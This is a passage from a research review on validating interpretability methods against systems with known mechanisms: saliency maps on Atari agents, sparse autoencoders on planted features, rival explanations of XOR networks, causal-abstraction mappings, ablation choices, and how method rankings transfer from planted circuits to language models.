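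Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran experiments of this kind on saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of the screen affects an agent's choice. They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. The papers interpreted bright areas as what the agent was focusing on in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. They gave further evidence for only three.

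They then watched agents play Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and stated three claims that the saliency maps seemed to support. To test these claims, they used a rewritten version of the games that let them set the position of every object. They changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. Most saliency methods instead blur or cover pixels, which can produce screens that the game never would.

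| Claim | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at a tunnel through the bricks | Move the tunnel sideways, or mirror the scene | The tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Freeze, reset or randomise the score, or make it count down | Saliency hardly changed, but the agent's rewards fell by varying amounts |
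| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies so that it can avoid them | Move enemies closer or further away | No clear effect on saliency |

The tests gave little support to the third claim, which had looked convincing to people watching the maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, only two of the five enemies showed a statistically clear link between distance and saliency. Saliency rose with distance for one and fell for the other. Neither link remained when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

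The second result partly supports saliency maps. The map correctly showed that the score affects the agent, since tampering with the score hurt the agent's play. But the map looked much the same whether the agent did well or badly, so it couldn't show how the agent uses the score.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. This seems right, although three claims about one type of agent are a small test. Some of the altered scenes were also unlike anything in training, such as an Amidar game that starts with a score of 3,000. An agent that had seen tunnels only on the right might have learned to aim only at those. The experiment refutes the general claim about tunnels but doesn't show what the agent learned instead. Atrey and colleagues also warn that an agent's concepts may be quite different from the variables of the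 game.

Maier and colleagues point out that an earlier study of saliency maps for Atari agents verified its maps in only one case, where the researchers had inserted the relevant feature themselves.

### Data with planted features

Sparse autoencoders can be tested on inserted features without any network at all. The researcher chooses a set of directions and generates artificial activations from them:

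activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each c is that feature's strength in this example (usually zero), and b is a constant. Using more features than dimensions reproduces superposition.

The most elaborate of these datasets comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. To generate one activation, the program

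1. draws a random number for each feature, with built-in correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be;
2. switches off any feature whose parent is off, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and keeps at most one of several incompatible features, such as "dog" and "bird";
3. gives each remaining feature a random strength and adds up the directions.

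The next task is to match the SAE's learned directions to the true ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, but simply taking the nearest true direction can count one feature twice:

| | True feature 1 | True feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Learned direction B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Both learned directions are closest to feature 1, for an average of 0.75. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the one-to-one matching with the highest total, which here pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, for an average of 0.6. They also measure how well each unit's activity predicts when its nearest feature is present. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes that matching becomes less meaningful if the true directions are similar to each other, because one learned direction can then resemble several of them.

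### Two features merged into one

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyses a case small enough to work out by hand. Feature 1 is the direction (1, 0), feature 2 is (0, 1), and feature 2 appears only with feature 1. Of every 100 activations, 60 are (0, 0), 10 are (1, 0) and 30 are (1, 1).

An SAE with a single unit can represent only one direction, so ideally it would learn one of the true features. It reconstructs each activation as the nearest point along its direction, and the error is the squared distance to that point.

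| Direction of the unit | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| Halfway: (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Lowest error: (0.76, 0.65) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

The true direction has more than six times the reconstruction error of the best mixture. Training therefore moves the unit away from the true direction, and a researcher who chose between SAEs by reconstruction error would choose the wrong one. Counting active units wouldn't help the researcher notice the mistake, because the unit is active in the same 40 cases with any of the three directions.

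The merged unit detects feature 1 perfectly, because it is active exactly when feature 1 is present. The mistake would show up if someone used its direction to add feature 1 to a network's activations, because that would also add a good deal of feature 2.

With two units, the SAE can represent both features, but a low error still doesn't guarantee that it has found them. Suppose one unit has the direction (1, 0) and the other (0.71, 0.71), and the first switches off whenever the second is active. This pair reconstructs every activation perfectly, as the true pair does, but it needs only 40 active units per 100 activations instead of 70, so training that rewards sparsity favors the wrong solution. Researchers call this feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with two units learned both features correctly when feature 2 sometimes appeared alone, which made the two features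 merely correlated. But they argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer units than the models have features.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

Larger experiments confirm that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 units, a quarter as many as there were features. The Matryoshka SAE, whose first units must reconstruct the data without the rest, was best at finding the features. Its units predicted their features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on the labels, but it reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active units one after another, reconstructed best but were poor at finding the features. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly reduced F1, as one would expect if SAEs merge correlated features.

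In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Their test was fairer to the SAEs in one respect, because they set the number of units and the average number active to match the planted features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

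The Matryoshka SAE was among the three that did badly here, although it was the best on SynthSAEBench. The two studies measure recovery differently and use different data. Random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768, and only SynthSAEBench has the hierarchies that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle. A ranking from one artificial dataset is therefore weak evidence of which SAE is best in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to examine SAE benchmarks, and includes a perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones as controls.

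Merging also may not be the main problem, despite what the small example suggests. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on nested features, where theory predicts merging. None recovered all the features, but none merged them either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet a typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true one, and about ten times too many units were active. Perhaps the merged solution has the lowest possible error but training doesn't find it.

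A unit can also have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined units that had passed a common test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Of these units, 9% in a well-trained SAE and 77% in a degraded one were never active when their feature was present. Some of these inactive units matched their feature's direction almost exactly. Checking both direction and activity would catch these failures and also the merged unit in the small example.

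Researchers studying real language models usually have only the models' activity as evidence. They look for units whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then intervene on those units to change that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that scores based on activity alone do not in general determine the effect of such an intervention.

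All of these experiments except the last use features that are straight lines. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) plants 128 features, half of them curved shapes such as circles and helices. An ordinary SAE reproduced the features with an average R² of 0.36, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a method that assigns a group of directions to each feature. Real models may have curved features too, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J stores numbers on a helix.

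## When a known program allows more than one correct explanation

Most of these tests accept only one answer, but a system can have several correct explanations even when every part of it is visible. These tests would then mark the other correct explanations as errors.

Exclusive or (XOR) is a small example. It is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an engineer can build it from AND, OR and NOT in at least two ways:

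either/both design: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

one-sided design: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designs give the same outputs, so behaviour alone can't show which one a system uses, but interventions can because the internal variables differ. In the one-sided design, copying "only A" into a run on (1, 1) changes the output to 1 if the value comes from a run on (1, 0), but not if it comes from a run on (0, 1). In the either/both design, the internal variables have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so copying a variable from either run always has the same effect.

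To run this test, researchers must know which wires to change and that each carries a 0 or a 1. In a trained network, they have to find out both.

### One game at three levels

Descriptions can also differ without conflicting. Suppose an enemy shot hits the player's cannon in an old game:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Transistors | Certain switches open or close, and the voltages on some wires change |
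| Instructions | The processor subtracts 1 from a byte in memory |
| Rules of the game | The player loses a life |

The descriptions in terms of transistors, instructions and game rules are all true, but they support different predictions. Only the transistor description can be used to predict what happens if a transistor gets stuck. The game rules are much shorter, but they hold in fewer situations. If a researcher writes 200 into the byte that counts lives, the processor still subtracts 1 correctly, but a rule that players can have at most three lives becomes false. Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding the 6502 covered the levels from transistors to instructions, so a method that recovered only the rules of Donkey Kong would not have met any part of it.

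A benchmark therefore has to choose a level of description. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulators of the 6502 processor, one at the level of transistors, one at the level of logic gates and one at the level of instructions. It compares them only on the contents of the registers and status flags. Agreement shows that the instruction-level account correctly predicts the contents of the accumulator, but it doesn't show what any particular transistor does.

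They also prove that, under certain conditions on how one samples the interventions, errors between levels can at most add up:

error from transistors to instructions ≤ error from transistors to gates + error from gates to instructions

Two descriptions of a program at neighbouring levels can both be accurate, so a method that reports gates when the answer key lists instructions isn't necessarily wrong.

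### Counting the explanations that pass

Rival explanations at the same level are a bigger problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they searched in two directions.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit in the network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the formulas' internal variables. They found 159 placements that passed every swap test, including some for each formula.

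Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts may be too low, because the search skipped circuits that contained more than 70% of the network. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but they showed no clear further drop beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

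These numbers exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are. For another XOR network of the same size, the paper lists some of the explanations in full, and many of them are closely related. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. Reading this neuron as a yes-or-no variable requires a threshold. In half of the 24 interpretations listed for one circuit, the threshold is between the highest and middle levels, so the neuron means "neither input is 1". In the other half, it is between the middle and lowest levels, so the neuron means "not both". The neuron roughly counts the 1s, and both readings discard part of that count.

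Other interpretations in the list differ only in situations that can't occur. Suppose P means "the inputs are not both 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". A later neuron could be interpreted as "P or Q" or simply as "P". These interpretations differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at once.

The swap tests on this network were also stricter than the totals suggest. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed. All four compute whether either input is 1 and whether both are. Two use the same neurons with the labels reversed, and the other two add a redundant step. The one-sided design isn't among them. The formulas could still fit in 12 places, partly because two neurons carry the same information. The tests therefore nearly settled what the network computes but left more doubt about where it does so.

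*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that are simple, predict new data, and are hard to adjust to fit contrary results. Simplicity can't always decide between explanations, because different measures of it can rank them differently. One can measure the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.

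### When the mapping does the work

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often allow a more flexible match. They translate a layer's activations h into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, and translate back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced)

The simplest choices of φ only rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens if φ can be as complicated as one likes. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is then some φ with which the network passes every swap test for that algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

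1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can act as a lookup table. If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, φ can store the algorithm's response to that input. If every output can be produced by some activations, φ can supply the ones that give the required answer. The swap test then succeeds because φ performs the computation, regardless of how the network works.

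Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice. One task was indirect object identification, for example working out that Kristi gave the mango to Juana. The candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When φ was a trained neural network, the swaps always gave the predicted answer in models of every size whose weights were still random. After full training, the swaps were less reliable in the two smallest models. A random model can't do the task, so its success must come from φ. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

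A simpler task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With a rotation as the mapping φ, the internal variables of two candidate algorithms were much harder to find in the third layer of a small network than in the first. With a more flexible φ, this difference disappeared, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the variables. A third algorithm, which only remembers the first object, never scored much above 50% with any φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect that φ was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but it may not be possible to find it in practice.

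The obvious reply is to limit φ, and Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if φ has to be linear. In the largest Pythia model, success with a linear φ roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task during training but was sometimes higher. A little of that success may therefore still come from φ rather than from the model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of mappings. If the class has no limits, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, but most of these implementation claims explain very little. They argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are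 alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces. The flexible mappings failed a test of this kind when Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and found that it did badly on other names.

I find this reply convincing in principle, but it doesn't say which limit is right.

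A linear φ can miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear φ can also find false variables by joining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject can appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

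Compiled transformers largely avoid this problem because Tracr assigns each variable its own dimensions in advance. This makes them useful for checking whether a search for mappings is too permissive. A researcher can run the search with an algorithm that the network is known not to use. If the swap tests still succeed, φ is too flexible.

### Right outputs with a wrong variable

In their 2026 benchmark, Méloux and colleagues built explanations that give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In one, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. For x = 6, both give z = 15. Copying m from another run doesn't expose the error. If m comes from a run with x = 9, for example, both give z = 21. Setting m directly to 12 does expose it, because the system then gives z = 15 and the false explanation predicts 11.

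This explanation is wrong if m refers to the number the system stores. But if m can be rescaled, 3x describes the variable as well as 2x does.

The benchmark covers ten systems, including a compiled transformer, and more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if they also disturbed the parts that an explanation left out. The researchers designed both the tests and the only family of measures that passed them all, so that result calls for some caution. Rare errors took more interventions to detect. For compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, one false explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list.

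### The choice of ablation

Anyone who disturbs the parts outside a circuit has to decide what to replace their activations with. In their 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues removed those parts altogether, which amounts to setting their contributions to zero. Tan and colleagues use values from a different prompt, and the 2026 benchmark uses random noise. These choices can give different circuits for the same network:

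| Part outside the circuit | Set to zero | Value from another input | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 2 | Answer can change | No effect | Answer can change |
| Carries only a token's position | Answer can change | No effect | Answer can change |
| Two backup parts, normally both 0, that matter only if they differ | No effect | No effect | Answer can change |

The last row is one of the benchmark's test cases. The output is m OR (a XOR b), and in normal use a and b are both 0, so the backup never affects the output.

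Each column corresponds to a different question, so none is the single correct one. Replacing the part's value with zeros tests whether the circuit works without the part. Replacing it with a value from another input tests whether the part carries information specific to this input. Replacing it with noise tests whether the part could affect the answer at all, including in states the network never enters.

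Even a compiled transformer has no single true circuit until someone specifies the ablation. In a program that reverses a list, for example, the connections that carry only positions belong to the circuit if a researcher replaces values with zeros, but not if the researcher swaps values between lists of the same length. In networks trained with SIIT, the penalty on parts outside the circuit makes the known circuit a more reliable reference for swaps than for zeros.

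Tan and colleagues define a circuit as a small set of connections that is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour, and say there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct one for a real transformer. Sufficiency alone does not make a circuit unique, because when either of two parts can do a job, a circuit that includes only one of them is sufficient, whichever one it is.

### Deciding when two explanations are the same

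It would help to know which of these many explanations differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva, whose congruity score separated sorting programs from counting programs, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They define this relative to a chosen level of description, because they found that a definition without one has absurd consequences. For example, their programs for sorting a list in ascending and descending order are equivalent under the description "sort, then compare with the expected list", but not under one that includes the order.

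Sun and Toneva also applied the score to language models that identify indirect objects. Average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The agreement isn't fully independent evidence, though, because they made their altered copies of each model by changing parts outside those published circuits. If a published circuit omits something important, the copies may no longer share the original's mechanism. Two Pythia models also resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and it remains unclear why.

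### Firm answers and conventions

Some entries in an answer key hold whatever a researcher decides about levels, mappings and ablations, and others don't:

| Entry in the answer key | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Flipping this bit at this moment turns that pixel white | Only the system and its starting state |
| Copying this activation from one given run into another changes the answer to 12 | Only the network and the two runs |
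| This part of the network holds x + y | Which mappings are allowed |
| The program subtracts a life | The level of description |
| This connection belongs to the circuit | The ablation, the inputs and the size of effect that counts |

The first two entries are firm because each states an intervention and its effect, and anyone with the system can repeat the intervention. A method that predicts such effects correctly deserves credit even if its circuit differs from the official one. Whether a connection belongs to a circuit is partly a convention, and a method may score low on this only because its designers chose a different ablation.

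To reward explanations that people can use, a benchmark needs conventions about the level of description and the mappings it allows, as well as firm entries. A complete list of what every bit flip does to an Atari game would contain no errors but explain almost nothing. The benchmark's designers should state these conventions before anyone runs a method, since a researcher who can choose them afterwards can make many different explanations pass.

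## Evidence on transfer from known systems to trained networks

Suppose a method finds the planted circuit in a small test network, and a researcher then runs it on GPT-J, where nobody knows the right answer. The earlier success should raise the researcher's trust in the new circuit, and a failure should have lowered it, by an amount that depends on the test.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

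Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the method works on trained networks ÷ chance of it if the method doesn't)

Suppose a researcher is 30% confident that a method works on trained networks, which is odds of 3 to 7, and the method then passes an easy test that 95% of working methods and 80% of non-working methods would pass. The pass multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19, which raises the researcher's confidence to 34%.

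| Result (illustrative numbers) | Chance if the method works | Chance if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy test | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Passes a hard test | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Fails the easy test | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Fails the easy test on a testbed with a quirk | 52.5% | 60% | 27% |

In the last row, the testbed has a quirk that trained networks lack and that makes half of all methods fail, good and bad alike. A working method then fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%, so failure is almost no evidence against a method. Compiled attention heads have such a quirk, because their gradients are close to zero even for tokens that matter.

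Thurnherr and Scheurer's rule for compiled transformers was that failing a test counts against a method, but passing proves little. The arithmetic supports this rule for easy tests only if the cause of the failure also exists in trained networks. It doesn't support the rule for hard tests, because passing one can be strong evidence for the method.

### Where known systems and trained networks differ

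Judging whether the cause of a failure also exists in trained networks requires knowing how those networks differ from the testbeds. Five differences come up repeatedly.

| Property of trained networks | Known systems that have it | Known systems that mostly lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Artificial activations, compressed Tracr models | Emulators, ordinary compiled transformers, planted circuits |
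| Redundant parts | The evolved Space Invaders network, small hand-built examples | Compiled transformers, planted circuits |
| Approximate computation | Othello and chess networks, planted circuits to a small degree | Emulators, compiled transformers |
| Very large scale | None with a fully known mechanism | All of them |
| No designer's plan | Othello and chess networks, the evolved network | Emulators, compiled transformers, planted circuits |

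Artificial activations have plenty of superposition, so researchers can use them to test whether a sparse autoencoder finds the right directions. But no network computes with these activations, so they can't show whether a circuit method could follow those directions from layer to layer.

Strict training discourages redundancy in planted networks. A method that removes one part at a time could therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss half of a circuit in a language model.

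GPT-J gets about a fifth of its two-digit sums wrong, and a good explanation of the model has to account for those errors as well as the correct answers. An exact testbed such as an emulator never makes arithmetic mistakes, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method's explanations account for them.

A method that scores well on a small network can be useless on a large one, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a method accepts 90% of true connections and 1% of false ones. In a network with 1,000 connections, 50 of them true, it returns 45 true connections and about 10 false ones. In a network with a million connections, 500 of them true, it returns 450 true connections and about 10,000 false ones. The resulting circuit is useless because about 96% of its connections are false. The largest transformer in TracrBench has about 1/3,000 as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter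 language model.

Trained networks lack a designer's plan, and this is the hardest property to reproduce in a test system because the answer key usually comes from the plan. Nobody planned the mechanisms of the Othello and chess networks, so their answer keys cover only the state of the board.

### Method rankings on a planted circuit and on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that allows a direct comparison by scoring the same methods on language models and on a network with a known circuit. The language models range from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and their tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The known circuit, in an InterpBench-style model, also performs indirect object identification.

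On the planted circuit, the score is edge AUROC. The language models have no known correct circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and summarise it in two ways. The performance ratio is roughly the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. The model distance is roughly the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that favours the right answer 1.3 times as strongly as the full model therefore gets a better performance ratio than an exact copy of the model would, but a worse model distance.

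The table shows the planted-circuit scores beside the model distances. Most of the figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), and those for exact patching come from *MIB*. The last column gives averages over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect objects (lower is better) | Language models, average (lower is better) |
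|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| EAP, replacing with another input's values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | |

All four gradient methods clearly beat random scores on both the network with the planted circuit and the language models, so the planted circuit was a reasonable test of whether the methods work at all. But results on it predicted their ranking poorly. The method that came last of the four on the planted circuit did best on the language models, and the one that came second did worst.

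The better replacement value also reversed. EAP did better with averages on the planted circuit, but with values from another input in all 11 language-model cases. The scoring explains part of this, because the language-model tests also fill in missing parts with values from another input. A researcher who used the planted circuit to choose the setting would still have chosen the wrong one, just as one who used compiled transformers to choose ACDC's setting would have wrongly chosen zeros.

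Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2, but on the planted circuit it scored below random, while EAP scored 0.73. This is strange because exact patching replaces each connection's value and measures the effect on the output, which EAP only estimates. It is hard to explain how a rough estimate could beat the real measurement unless something about the planted network or the scoring is odd. The scoring is slightly off in any case, since random scores should give 0.5 and gave 0.44. Discarding every method that fails on a known circuit would have ruled out the method that worked best on GPT-2.

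One planted circuit is a very small sample, though, and a larger test agrees better with the language models. On the 16 main InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found EAP-IG well ahead of plain EAP. In all 11 language-model cases, the version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs likewise has a better performance ratio than the version of EAP that uses another input's values. For GPT-2, the ratios are 1.85 for EAP-IG and 1.20 for EAP. The ranking from the single planted circuit didn't match this, which is about what one would expect if single testbeds are noisy.

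A deeper problem with reading any of these figures as evidence about transfer is that edge AUROC measures agreement with the true circuit, while the language-model scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour. The two measures can disagree even on a single network. For example, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the answers of InterpBench models better than the planted circuits did. The rankings may therefore have reversed more because the measure changed than because the network did. Computing the model distance on the planted network too would help separate these explanations.

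### Newer methods and transfer between language models

Arad and colleagues describe a 2025 shared task in which researchers could submit new methods to the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on GPT-2, up from 1.85 for the better version of EAP-IG. Another computed scores on many resamples of the data and dropped connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, which gave some of the lowest model distances. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

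None of the new methods was scored on the planted circuit, so we can't tell whether a known system would have predicted their success. But their results show that transfer is hard even between two trained networks. A method that scores whole paths from input to output had a model distance of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2, as good as any method. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its distance was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random scores. The resampling method had a distance of 0.07 on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 and 0.45 on the same questions in Llama-3.1.

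This makes the planted circuit's record look less bad. If a result on GPT-2 doesn't reliably predict a result on Qwen-2.5, we shouldn't expect a tiny artificial network to predict both.

### Locating variables

*MIB* also covers methods for finding a variable, such as the carried 1 in a two-digit sum. Each method selects features of the model's activations, and a swap test then checks the selection.

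Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses examples of the variable to learn which directions to swap. Other methods learn to select from a fixed set of features, either SAE units or single entries of the activation (loosely called neurons). The table shows the percentage of swaps that worked, averaged over layers.

| Features swapped | A city's continent (Gemma-2) | The carried 1 (Llama-3.1) | Position of the right answer (Gemma-2) |
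|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 63 |
| Selected SAE units | 64 | 38 | 51 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 35 | 44 |

Neurons have a higher average score than SAE units in all 12 combinations of model and variable for which Arad and colleagues list both, by 1 to 12 points. Mueller and colleagues note one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where the SAE's best layer leads by one point, 72% to 71%. They also found that SAE results vary widely, from close to the best method to close to the worst.

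This result is disappointing for SAEs, whose purpose is to provide better units than neurons, but it fits the evidence from known systems quite well. In the Othello and chess networks and in SynthSAEBench, methods trained on the labels found the variables more reliably than SAEs did. DAS, which also learns from labelled examples, does best here. Of all the findings from known systems, this ordering seems to have transferred most cleanly, perhaps because it depends on something general, namely whether the method is given labels for the variable it should find.

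Every method scores low on the carried 1. DAS reaches 65% in its best layer of Llama-3.1 and only 35% in Gemma-2. The methods may miss the variable, or the models may not carry at all, which would fit the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Testing a network with a planted carry variable could help decide between these explanations. If DAS easily found the variable there under realistic conditions, its low score on Gemma-2 would be stronger evidence that Gemma-2 has no such variable.

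The team that entered this part of the shared task added non-linear steps to DAS and raised its average score for the continent variable in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues repeat Sutter and colleagues' warning about flexible mappings and ask for more controls.

### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Testbeds built from RASP would be more relevant if ordinary training also produced programs of that kind. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (February 2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way, each on a single task, and tried to turn them into short programs of this kind.

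The procedure has two main steps:

1. Rewrite the transformer as a program in a version of RASP that allows uneven attention. This is exact if one can replace each normalisation step, which rescales the activations, with a fixed linear operation. The program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so it can be enormous.
2. Delete every line whose removal makes little difference to the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the matching token" where that works.

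For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became a 56-line program and a four-layer model became a 16,201,616-line program. After the deletions, both programs had three lines. The shortened program counts how often each character occurs and picks the one with the highest count.

A model that checks nested brackets gives a good idea of what the method can recover. The brackets may be at most four deep, and at each point the model has to list the symbols that may come next. The recovered program gives equal attention to everything so far, including the start marker. After a start marker and "(", the proportions are:

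| | Start marker | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the symbols so far | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

The share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by ¼, which equals the share of one start marker, so the current depth is 1. The program allows another opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0. Tracr's compiled heads also use the start marker to turn an average back into a count. Training produced much the same method without anyone specifying it, which makes compiled transformers look somewhat less artificial than they do from their weights.

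Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Earlier theory had predicted that a transformer copes with longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for its task. The results mostly fit that prediction:

| | Tasks where the model coped with longer inputs | Programs recovered | Tasks where it didn't | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
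| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues counted a program as recovered if it gave the same output as the model on at least 90% of random inputs. The test for each input was strict, because the program had to match the model at every scored position. But a recovered program could still differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and they kept the shortest program that met the threshold.

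Matching outputs is stronger evidence here than it was for the decompiled Tracr weights, because the program is what remains of the model's own computation after the deletions. Different deletion settings, or a different random seed in training, can still produce different programs, although in practice they were often similar.

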